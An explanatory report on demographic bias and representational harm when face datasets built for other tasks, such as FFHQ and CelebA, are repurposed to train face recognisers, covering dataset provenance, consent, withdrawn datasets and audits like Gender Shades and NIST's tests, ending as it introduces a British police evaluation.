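# Bias and representational harm when face datasets built for one purpose are used to train recognition systems

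## What does a recogniser learn, and what are face datasets built for?

Face recognition software identifies whose face an image shows by comparing it with other face images. Phones use it to verify their owners, border agencies to check travellers, and police forces to search photo archives. The model that makes the comparison, called a recogniser, is trained on face photographs, often hundreds of thousands of them. Some developers have trained recognisers on datasets that other researchers built for a different task, such as generating new faces or detecting smiles. Using a dataset for a task other than its original one is called repurposing.

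Training a recogniser on a face dataset built for another purpose raises two concerns. One is demographic bias, meaning the recogniser may make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. The other is representational harm, meaning the dataset, including its labels, can misdescribe, demean or erase a group. Whether repurposing leads to either depends a good deal on how recognisers work.

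### From photograph to decision

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes the standard steps in face recognition on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public benchmarks of the technology. A detector finds the face in the picture, and the software straightens and crops it so that every face is in roughly the same position. A neural network then converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (usually 512, according to Yucer, Tektas and colleagues in *Racial Bias within Face Recognition*). The software compares this embedding with that of another photograph and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system classifies the two photographs as showing the same person.

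A common way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If an embedding had only two numbers, the faces (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would accept the first pair as the same person and reject the second.

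A raw score means little without a threshold, because each vendor uses its own scale. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 gave the pair 6,803.72 and one from 2025 gave it 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 gave it 0.562 and missed the match. The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy, and nearly always uses the same one for everybody. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, treat this shared threshold as crucial because it leads to unequal errors if one group's scores run higher than another's.

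A recogniser has to work on people it wasn't trained on, so training aims at a general ability to extract whatever distinguishes one person from another. In *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014) trained a network to sort photographs of 10,575 named people by identity. About two thirds of the network's parameters were in the final layer, which did the sorting and has no further use once training ends. The layer just before it produces the embedding, which is 320 numbers per face in their design.

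Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, trained a network to tell some eight thousand celebrities apart, using only identity labels. For single units in the network's last layer, they separately averaged the faces that drew strong, medium and weak responses. The average face changed smoothly along what a human viewer would call gender for one unit, and along race for another. The last layer was also better than earlier layers at predicting traits that stay with a person, and worse at predicting things like expressions and hats. This makes sense because sorting by identity pushes the network to become insensitive to whatever varies among photographs of one person and sensitive to whatever differs between people, and it can learn which is which only from the training set.

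### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Verification compares two images to check whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks with a face. Identification searches a gallery of many people for the one in the picture, as when a shop compares everyone at its door with photographs of suspected shoplifters. Facial analysis estimates an attribute from a face without identifying the person, such as whether a customer looks old enough to buy an age-restricted product.

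Face recognition and facial analysis work differently. A gender classifier assigns a single image to one of its built-in categories, whereas a recogniser has no categories and can only compare images. NIST therefore tests the two under separate programmes. Public debate has often confused them, and Grother and colleagues complain that two studies of gender classification, which found poor accuracy on Black women, had been "widely cited to indict" recognition algorithms that neither study had tested. Gender Shades, the best-known audit in this field, tested gender classification, so it provides evidence about facial analysis but at most indirect evidence about recognisers.

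### Two errors, and who pays for them

A recogniser can go wrong in two ways, and each has a rate that depends on the threshold *T*:

- False match rate = different-person pairs scoring *T* or more ÷ all different-person pairs
- False non-match rate = same-person pairs scoring below *T* ÷ all same-person pairs

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. Owners who care about security therefore choose a high threshold and accept some rejections. Apple puts the chance of a false match on its Face ID phone lock at about one in a million, and warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

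In verification, a false non-match affects the rightful user, who cannot open the phone or has to wait at the border gate. A second attempt usually fixes it. A false match lets an impostor in, which harms the system's owner and the person being impersonated.

In identification, a false match can harm someone who never chose to use the system. Grother and colleagues list false accusation, detention and deportation among the possible results. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that followed a face recognition misidentification. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The same article describes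 how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters, and how staff acting on false matches confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. A false non-match in identification can instead benefit the person in the photograph and harm the agency, as when someone applying for a second visa under a false name goes unnoticed.

When investigators run identification searches, they often set the threshold to zero, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the fifty closest, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. A human then chooses among them, so the result depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement and little on the algorithm's false match rate. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at making this choice.

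### What training needs from a dataset

Yi and colleagues write that a recognition dataset needs "face image and identity", and the identity is harder to obtain. They built their dataset, CASIA-WebFace, from the film site IMDb, where each celebrity has a page with a main photograph and usually a gallery. In about 900,000 images from the pages of 38,423 people, they detected more than 1.5 million faces, most of them in group pictures. They used each person's main photograph as a reference, assigned the remaining faces using an existing recogniser and the name tags on each picture, and checked the result by hand. They dropped everyone with fewer than 15 face images. They also dropped 1,043 people whose names appeared in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set, so that nobody would appear in both the training and test data. That left 494,414 images of 10,575 people, with some wrong labels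 that they thought too few to matter.

Training on many people teaches the network how faces differ. Several photographs of each person, with different lighting, angles, expressions and ages, teach it which differences to disregard. The network needs identity labels to learn that a laughing face in profile and a solemn one seen from the front belong to the same person. The number of photographs per person can matter as much as the total. A private Facebook dataset of the same period held 4.4 million images of only 4,030 people, around a thousand each. Labeled Faces in the Wild has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, a little over two each, which is enough for testing on pairs of images but few for training.

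### Three datasets compared

CelebA and FFHQ came out of other projects. Liu and colleagues published CelebA to train software that labels facial attributes, and paid a professional company to mark every image with 40 yes/no answers, among them "Smiling", "Male", "Big Nose" and "Attractive". The photographs had already been used for recognition. Liu and colleagues selected them from the CelebFaces collection, and Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*, had trained a face verification system on a version of that collection with the same number of images and people as CelebA (202,599 images of 10,177 people). *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the official page from MMLAB, the Hong Kong laboratory that made CelebA, still lists recognition among the possible uses, but the laboratory releases the identities only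 on request.

FFHQ is a synthesis dataset, collected to train generators, which are models that learn from photographs to produce new face images. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced it with a new generator in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, and valued it for its image quality and variety. They scored generators by how closely the statistics of the generated images resembled those of 50,000 training photographs. The score did not depend on who the people in the photographs were, so the researchers had no reason to identify them.

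| | CASIA-WebFace | CelebA | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for | Recognition | Labelling facial attributes | Training generators |
| Images | 494,414 | 202,599 | 70,000 |
| People | 10,575 | 10,177 | Not recorded |
| Images per person | About 47, never under 15 | About 20 | Not recorded |
| Labels | Identity | 40 yes/no attributes; identity on request | Facial landmark points; no identity |
| Source | Celebrity pages on IMDb | Celebrity photographs from the web | Openly licensed photographs on Flickr |
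| Faces turned 45° or more | About 13% | No comparable estimate | About 4% |

The most obvious obstacle to training a recogniser on FFHQ is that the dataset doesn't identify the people in it. NVIDIA, which made the dataset, records each image's web address, licence, upload date and author, but the author is the person who posted the picture, who may not be in it. An existing recogniser could group the 70,000 faces by similarity. Yi and colleagues grouped faces in much the same way, but they had a main photograph and name tags to work from, and had looked for people with many pictures. FFHQ's makers had no reason to look for several pictures of the same person, so most groups would probably contain only one picture. The training data would then include tens of thousands of different people but almost no examples of how one person's face changes.

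CelebA is better suited to recognition. With the identity labels, it is a usable but modest recognition set, with well under half as many images per person as CASIA-WebFace. The 40 attribute labels, which were the expensive part of making it, do little for recognition, since two strangers can easily share all of them.

A subtler problem is that FFHQ has very few pictures of faces in profile. The figures in the table's last row come from *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023), for which Huber, Luu and colleagues ran a head-pose estimator over FFHQ and CASIA-WebFace. The estimator is off by about eight degrees on average, so the shares are approximate, but the gap is wide. Full-profile pictures make up an estimated 0.02% of FFHQ, or about 14 pictures, against 1.06% of CASIA-WebFace, or more than 5,000. Recognisers in use today have to cope with such views. Grother put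 a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people, and 2026 algorithms ranked it first when they searched with a full-profile picture of him taken ten years after the portrait.

FFHQ also has a narrow range of image quality, since every picture is a sharp 1024×1024 crop. This matters because recognisers can fail on poor input. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels producing a high score against a different person's photograph. This is the easiest of the gaps to fill, because a developer can shrink or blur a sharp picture, whereas such simple edits can't turn a single frontal photograph into a profile view or show the same face ten years later.

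FFHQ was built for image synthesis from photographs posted on Flickr under permissive licences, and NVIDIA says that it inherits that website's biases. A dataset built for recognition can be less varied, however, as CASIA-WebFace is in perceived race and age. Huber and colleagues used a classifier to assign perceived race, and it labelled about 80% of CASIA-WebFace as white, against about 67% of FFHQ. (Their published percentages for FFHQ add up to 107, so at least one is a misprint.) Their rough age estimates put about 16% of FFHQ in the classes up to age 12, against 2% of CASIA-WebFace. For CASIA-WebFace, Yi and colleagues took the celebrities listed on IMDb and said nothing about their demographic mix, and a developer who adopts FFHQ takes on a mix that came about with as little planning. This matters because, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a recogniser can produce more false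 matches for a group that is under-represented in its training images, even if the photographs it later compares are of good quality.

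## How do faces gathered for another purpose come to train recognisers?

In *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), Hanley, Khandelwal and colleagues warned that repurposing a face dataset could cause bias and representational harm, giving the example of one that suits face synthesis but ends up training a recogniser. They did not demonstrate this harm or name such a dataset. Of the three works they cited in support, two tested gender classifiers and the third is a book on race and technology.

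Developers repurpose face photographs in five main ways. They can train a recogniser on the photographs themselves, train it on a cropped or relabelled copy, or start from a model that somebody else trained on the photographs. They can also use the photographs to train software that sharpens pictures before they reach the recogniser, or to train a generator whose output becomes the recogniser's training data.

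### From photo shoots to the web

Reuse is cheap today because so many face photographs are online in ready-made sets. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveyed 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019, which together hold about 145 million images. Early researchers had to recruit people to photograph. The US government's FERET dataset cost $6.5 million and took 15 photography sessions between 1993 and 1996 to collect 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Papers from those years often mention that the people photographed had consented.

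Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 dataset of Yahoo News photographs, prompted many more datasets built from web pictures, which were cheaper and more varied. In 2014, Facebook's DeepFace came close to human accuracy after training on four million profile images, and other researchers then wanted millions of images too. The average dataset grew from 11,250 images between 1996 and 2007 to about 2.6 million after 2014. Raji and Fried write that obtaining consent became unmanageable at that size.

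According to a summary of the survey in the newsletter The Hustle, consented photo shoots made up 100% of data sources in the first period and 8.7% in the latest. The first figure is based on only five datasets, so the recent one is more informative. Even volunteers who consented to a photo shoot may have agreed to only one use of their images. Raji and Fried note that machine learning researchers have often tested their models on emotion datasets from psychology.

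### Using the photographs themselves

In *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem* (2022), Adam Harvey, who investigates image datasets for the project Exposing.ai, traces the best-documented case of direct reuse. Flickr users had posted pictures under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on conditions the author chooses, such as giving credit or not making money from it. In 2014 researchers from Yahoo and several other organisations published YFCC100M, a list of links to about 99 million of these pictures, as a general resource for multimedia research, and described it as "free and legal to use". Harvey argues that other researchers took this to mean they could ignore the conditions.

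A team at the University of Washington used YFCC100M to build MegaFace, a dataset for testing and developing face recognition on a much larger scale than before. The first version had a million faces. A later one had 4,753,320 face images of 672,057 people, about seven per person, from 48,383 Flickr accounts. The dataset could be used for recognition without names partly because people photograph the same relatives and friends repeatedly, so software can group the matching faces within one person's albums.

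Harvey checked the licences through Flickr in 2020 and found that 69% of the MegaFace photographs barred commercial use. All of them required credit, and MegaFace gave none. Through a public records request, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill obtained the list of organisations that had asked for the dataset, which includes Google, Facebook, Huawei, NVIDIA and the camera maker Hikvision. *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created “In the Wild”* (Harvey, 2021) adds the Turkish police and the founder of the face recognition company Clearview AI. Harvey treats the list as evidence of commercial use, which slightly overstates it, because a request doesn't show that anyone trained a product on the images. The list does show how widely the photographs spread, and researchers at Alibaba, Samsung and SenseTime did use MegaFace in published work.

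IBM also started from YFCC100M when it built Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million annotated face images released in 2019. It wanted to make face recognition fairer, since existing datasets consisted mostly of light-skinned men. It used only photographs with Creative Commons licences, and their most common tags included "party", "family" and "wedding". After NBC News reported on the dataset in March 2019, IBM faced a class action, and it has stopped distributing the images. Brett Gaylor, a Canadian filmmaker, found his honeymoon photographs in both MegaFace and Diversity in Faces.

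Both teams intended to work on face recognition from the start. The pictures' purpose changed earlier, when the teams took family pictures from a general collection and turned them into biometric data.

### Cropping and relabelling

A derivative dataset can make its parent's images usable for a task that the parent didn't suit. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined how often this happens. They went through 946 papers that cited one of three datasets or their derivatives:

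- Labeled Faces in the Wild, the test set of news photographs
- MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of about ten million images of 100,000 people, which Microsoft built for face recognition
- DukeMTMC, video of students walking across the Duke University campus, which researchers there recorded with eight cameras

The researchers found 41 derivatives: 35 datasets and six families of trained models. They judged that 21 of these made a new application possible that could raise ethical questions. Seven added labels for sensitive attributes, including gender, race and attractiveness. The count is a minimum because the researchers knew of no systematic way to find every derivative. The proportion is harder to generalise because they deliberately chose popular datasets with known ethical problems.

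DukeMTMC is Peng and colleagues' clearest example. Its makers built it to test software that tracks several people across several cameras. Other researchers then used the boxes already marked in the data to crop individual people out of the video frames. They published the result as DukeMTMC-ReID, a benchmark for person re-identification, which means finding the same person again in another camera's footage. As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, a program could do all of the cropping, so the new dataset cost far less than filming and annotating people would have. In their sample, 142 papers used the cropped version and 14 used the original.

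Re-identification is related to face recognition but distinct from it, because it often relies on clothing and build. Even so, it brought the DukeMTMC footage into surveillance research. The dataset's makers had never worked on face recognition and didn't intend their data for it, as Peng and colleagues note in an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*.

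A derived dataset can itself become the source of another. In 2019 another team built DiveFace from 139,677 MegaFace images, labelling each one with a gender and one of three ethnic groups in the hope of training fairer recognisers. A photographer would have to trace a picture from Flickr through YFCC100M and MegaFace to DiveFace to learn that it now has an ethnic label.

### Passing on a trained model

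Developers often download not a set of photographs but a recogniser that somebody else has already trained. They can use it as it is or continue its training on a smaller set of their own photographs. Either way, the new system depends on images that its developer may never have looked at.

Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft had licensed the images only for non-commercial research. Three repositories kept that restriction, nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. The owners weren't necessarily breaking Microsoft's terms, because it is unclear whether limits on a dataset extend to a model trained on it.

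To find out what developers do in practice, Peng and colleagues read 14 online discussions about the commercial use of such models. Most concerned ImageNet, a general image collection, and one concerned FFHQ. A representative of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning toolkit, wrote that a model's weights might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", but added that there was no official answer. Peng and colleagues call this evidence tentative and anecdotal. MS-Celeb-1M was a recognition dataset from the outset, so its task stayed the same while who could use it, and for what, changed.

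### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Microsoft and the makers of DukeMTMC both took their datasets offline in April 2019, after critics objected that the people in them had never consented. Microsoft said that "the research challenge is over", and a creator of DukeMTMC apologised in the student newspaper. Neither asked researchers to stop using the data. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), the makers of three out of six prominent withdrawn datasets gave no reason for the removal.

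Peng and colleagues then looked at papers from 2020 in their sample, which covered about a fifth of the papers they had collected on these two datasets.

| Uses in 2020 papers | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Trained models | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

Scaled up, this means hundreds of uses in the year after the withdrawal, nearly all through copies and models that the original makers didn't control. The withdrawal failed to stop the use of the data, but some of the research had probably begun before April 2019, so the figures don't show that hundreds of teams ignored it.

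*Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) listed 16 collections of real photographs for training recognisers. Three had always been private. The original makers had stopped distributing ten of the other 13, including CASIA-WebFace, though people often share copies online. One of the three still being distributed was MS1MV2, a set of 5.8 million images made by cleaning the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M.

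Papers from 2026 continue to draw on such data. *FunFace* (2026) proposes a new way to train recognisers and reports results on images from MS-Celeb-1M so that the method can be compared fairly with older ones. It acknowledges the dataset's withdrawal and encourages others to use alternatives. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a study of methods for removing identity from face pictures, lists both MS1MV2 and MegaFace among its sources. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) uses a copy of WebFace42M, a set of 42 million images, obtained from its official site in December 2024. By the time the paper was published, the site was an empty parking page. These individual cases don't show how common the practice is now, but the need for comparison helps explain it, since a new method looks convincing only beside older results on the same data.

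### FFHQ and the notice of 2022

Unlike those datasets, FFHQ is still available from its maker, NVIDIA, which released it in 2019 and asks people in a notice not to use it for face recognition. NVIDIA's researchers downloaded pictures from Flickr, then used dlib, an open-source program, to find 68 points on each face and used those points to rotate and crop the picture. Automatic filters removed unsuitable images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then removed the remaining statues, paintings and photographs of photographs.

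Harvey audited the FFHQ dataset in *FFHQ Dataset*, a page he published on Exposing.ai in August 2023. Its 70,000 faces come from 67,646 photographs on 14,522 Flickr accounts, and neither the photographers nor the people pictured gave explicit consent. Harvey argues that the images were also convenient for face recognition research because NVIDIA had already straightened and cropped every face.

On 8 March 2022 NVIDIA added a notice to the description of its FFHQ dataset that it is "not intended for, and should not be used for," the development or improvement of facial recognition technologies. Sony AI put the same wording in the documentation of its own face dataset, *A View From Somewhere* (2023). Copies of FFHQ had been circulating for about three years when NVIDIA added its notice. Harvey found the dataset in at least three repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data,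 and in a software kit that loads the whole set with two lines of code. Someone who obtains it that way could easily miss the notice.

The audit counted more than 2,600 papers on Google Scholar that use or mention FFHQ, and over 255 patent publications. NVIDIA held at least 11 patents based on research with the dataset, and Adobe at least eight. Most of the patents concern image generation. Harvey writes that FFHQ is widely used for biometric purposes, which is fair if biometrics includes facial analysis. The papers he names are weaker evidence about recognisers, because they mostly estimate traits such as gender from part of a face, for example the mouth or the area around the eyes and forehead, although he describes some of this work as face recognition.

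FFHQ's derivatives are similar. FFHQ-Aging (2020) added age and gender labels so that a generator could show a person growing older, and another version added labels for emotion, head pose and facial hair. Skylab Technologies made FFHQR (2021) to develop photo retouching software. In 2023 researchers from Nanjing University and Tencent published FFHQ-UV, which turns the faces into textures for 3D models. Harvey suggests that 3D faces could help recognition, but he gives no example. None of these datasets adds the identity labels that a recogniser ordinarily needs for training.

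NVIDIA allows people to opt out by removing or restricting their photograph on Flickr, or tagging it as off limits to computer vision, and then sending NVIDIA an email. Harvey found that 3,262 of the photographs had disappeared from public view on Flickr by 2019 and 7,734, or more than 11%, by August 2023, but they remained in FFHQ. In 2022 he reported that NVIDIA had not removed any pictures since the release and hadn't answered his question about whether anyone had opted out. A successful request would affect only NVIDIA's own copy.

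### Sharpening a picture before recognition

One of the patents Harvey found, from China, uses FFHQ to improve face recognition without identity labels. It uses the photographs to train a super-resolution model, which turns a small or blurry picture into a larger, sharper one. Developers usually train such a model by shrinking good photographs and having it restore them, so FFHQ's sharp images are well suited to the task. When a camera captures a tiny face, the system enlarges it before passing it to the recogniser.

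The recogniser in such a system may never have trained on FFHQ, but the super-resolution model has to fill in the detail missing from the small picture using what it learned about other faces. If it learned from few faces of a certain group, it could plausibly restore that group's features less accurately and cause errors that the recogniser alone wouldn't make. This is an inference from how the method works. A patent is also evidence that somebody designed a system, but little evidence that anyone has put it into service.

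### Training on generated faces

The clearest route from FFHQ to a recogniser is through a generator. A developer trains the generator on real photographs, uses it to produce several images for each of thousands of synthetic identities, and trains a recogniser on these images. FFHQ's lack of identity labels no longer matters, because the developer decides which generated images count as the same identity.

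*SDFR* (2024) documents a competition in which teams trained recognisers on synthetic faces. The rules barred teams from training a generator on real photographs with identity labels, but allowed photographs without them, giving FFHQ as the example. Two years earlier, NVIDIA had asked people not to use FFHQ to develop face recognition. The organisers said they wanted to let teams investigate the limits of such datasets. They added that, outside the competition, nobody should train generators for responsible face recognition on large web collections, labelled or not.

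The rules also let teams use an existing recogniser to steer the generator, for instance to check that two generated images look like the same person. Synthetic data can therefore depend on two sets of photographs of real people, one used to train the generator and the other to train the recogniser. Someone who downloads only the finished images would have to read the documentation to learn about either set.

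Borsukiewicz and colleagues found 25 synthetic face recognition datasets from 2018 to 2025, 16 of them publicly available. Not all of these datasets derive from FFHQ, and at least one, DigiFace-1M, uses 3D computer models of faces instead of a generator. Some researchers also treat restrictions more strictly than the competition did. *CemiFace* (2024), which introduces a synthetic dataset, states that it avoided data whose makers had banned using it for face recognition.

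## What have audits found about errors and about the datasets behind them?

Anyone with access to a face system can audit it for demographic bias by running photographs through it and counting the errors for each group. Auditors don't need the vendor's training images and rarely see them, so audits are much better at measuring bias than at explaining it.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) began *Gender Shades* by examining two face benchmarks that other researchers used. IJB-A, which NIST released in 2015, contains photos of 500 public figures and was designed to be geographically diverse. Adience, released in 2014, tests gender and age classification, and 2,194 of the people in it appear clearly enough to label. One of the two researchers used a single photo of each person to assign a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and assess skin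 cancer risk.

The Fitzpatrick scale has six skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, because a judgement made from a photograph can easily be off by one type. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories vary between countries and cover a wide range of appearances. The scale is skewed towards lighter skin, as three of its six types fit people perceived as white.

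By this count, 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries where people's skin types tend towards opposite ends of the range, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. The portraits came from government websites, so the audit also used photographs taken for another purpose, but these showed public figures and had permissive licences.

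| Share of people | IJB-A | Adience | Pilot Parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Darker men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial gender classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each product labelled every face as female or male. The next table gives the share of each group that the products labelled wrongly.

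| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The Face++ figure for lighter women is probably a misprint, since the published totals imply 9% to 10%.)

All three products did worst on darker women, who were about a fifth of the parliamentarians but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. A company that looked only at the last column could have thought its product was ready for sale. The problem would have been even harder to see with Adience, where only 7.4% of the people are darker women. A product that misclassified 34.7% of them would lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy.

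Image quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and the 437 parliamentarians had the widest range of skin types. The products misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker women there, and no more than 5.7% of any other group. The comparison is coarse, because only about 27 of those parliamentarians were lighter women.

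Gender Shades suggested that darker skin may go together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were scarce in the products' training data. The paper couldn't test this because the vendors' documentation described their methods vaguely and didn't mention training data. IJB-A and Adience are test sets, and nobody has shown that any of the three companies trained on them. The skin-type counts show that researchers were testing on skewed data, which makes skewed training data plausible but doesn't establish what caused the products' errors.

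The audit also provides no direct evidence about recognisers. A gender classifier that labels a woman as male has misgendered her, which is a harm in itself, but it hasn't confused her with anyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification and verification to future work. They had included Face++ because earlier research found that recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to do better on their own populations, and they wanted to see whether gender classification followed the same pattern. The benchmark included no East Asian parliament, so the audit couldn't really test this.

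### What happened after the companies were named

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) used the same benchmark to test whether publicly naming the three companies had reduced their error rates. Overall error had fallen by between 5.72 and 8.3 percentage points. Microsoft started at 6.3%, so its new rate can have been at most about 0.6%. Two companies that the first audit hadn't covered did much worse. Amazon's product had an overall error rate of 8.66% and misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women. Kairos's figures were 6.60% and 22.50%.

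This suggests that the publicity worked, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may also have improved from a worse starting point. The named companies knew exactly which kind of photograph to work on, and a lower error rate on parliamentary portraits may not carry over to a blurry picture from a shop camera.

The companies removed a large part of the errors between the two audits, so those errors weren't an unavoidable feature of the task. The improvement doesn't show how they did it, because adding training images, redesigning the model or moving the cut-off between its two labels could each have produced the same drop.

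### NIST tests the recognisers

In December 2019, Grother and colleagues published the first large public test of demographic bias in face recognition itself. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US government files. For the immigration photographs, they used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for those born in Eastern Europe. In American police photographs, they were highest for American Indians. Women had more false matches than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.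 When systems searched a gallery instead of comparing two pictures, African American women had raised false match rates.

A number of algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, while many other algorithms had high ones. If East Asian faces were harder to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms should have had high rates too. The cause therefore probably lies in how developers build and train their systems. The most obvious explanation is that developers in China train on more East Asian faces.

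This is still indirect evidence about training data, because NIST knew where each developer was based but not which images it had used. Developers in China may also test their systems on local faces before release and adjust them until the errors fall, which would improve the results even if the original training set were no different. In the news release, preserved in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019), Grother said that his team did "not explore what might cause these differentials".

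### The industry's objections

Supporters of the technology interpret the same results more favorably. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, points out that NIST accepts algorithms from anyone, including research groups whose software has never been used outside the laboratory. The worst of these missed up to 99% of true matches, while the best missed under 1% for both Black women and white men. For gallery searches, NIST had described the differences in false matches between demographic groups as "undetectable" for some highly accurate algorithms.

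In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association counted six suppliers in that last category. It noted that verification error rates were generally below 1%, and argued that nobody could have reduced the differences this much if bias were inherent in the technology.

Much of this is right. An average over 189 algorithms is a poor guide to a particular product, and the spread between algorithms is strong evidence that large gaps are avoidable. The argument that the rates are too small to matter is weaker. In its slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, NIST responds to the reaction "so what?" to its 2019 report by explaining that a tiny false match rate grows with the size of the gallery.

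Suppose a system searches for someone who isn't in the gallery by comparing the photograph with each of *N* faces, and each comparison has a chance *f* of producing a false match. The chance of at least one false match in the whole search, often called the false alarm rate, is

1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when the result is small.

NIST gives a made-up example with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the system never confuses a woman with a man. These small rates produce a false alarm in about 20% of searches with a woman's photograph (20,000 × 0.00001) and 0.8% of searches with a man's, although women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

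The formula assumes that the system makes *N* separate comparisons. Some systems instead adjust the scores according to the rest of the gallery, or use a faster search method that skips most comparisons. NIST reports that some of these systems keep the false alarm rate steady as the gallery grows, so it tests searches separately.

### Where recognition stood in 2026

Seven years after the first report, the best algorithms had become much more accurate, but the gaps remained. In a June 2026 talk, Grother showed one algorithm's results at a single threshold, which NIST had set to give an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. By country of birth, the rate for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 for Poland, 1 in 3,700 for India, 1 in 1,600 for Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana.

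The range is even wider when women and older people are included. For the same algorithm at the same threshold, NIST found a false match rate of 1 in 200 for women aged up to 20 born in Kenya, and 1 in 72 for women over 65 born in Nigeria. The photographs were well-lit frontal portraits, so poor image quality can't account for these results.

Searches show similar gaps. Grother gave an example in which NIST had set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 1 in 500. Searches with photographs of East Asian women returned a false match with another East Asian woman 1 time in 16, while the corresponding rate for Eastern European men was about 1 in 1,300.

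Part of that eighty-fold gap comes from the makeup of the gallery. Six months earlier, NIST had described a version with 94,115 East Asian women and 17,188 Eastern European men, which gave an East Asian woman over five times as many chances of a false match. If the gallery hadn't changed since, adjusting for this leaves a gap of around fifteen-fold. NIST makes a similar correction by dividing each group's false alarm rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery. On this measure, one algorithm's false match rate for West African women was about 60 times its rate for Eastern European women, while for another algorithm the ratio was about 4.

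The difference between 60 and 4 matters to anyone choosing a system. NIST reports that leading algorithms generally distribute errors unevenly, with exceptions, and that some developers have reduced the differences since 2019. It advises buyers to know their algorithm and to set the threshold for the group with the most false alarms. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the disparities also remained in the latest verification results.

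### The British police test

Laboratory rankings include many algorithms that no police force uses. In *Facial Recognition Technologies*, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested an algorithm that British police use daily to search the photographs in the Police National Database, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, version 5.5. The Home Office commissioned the work.

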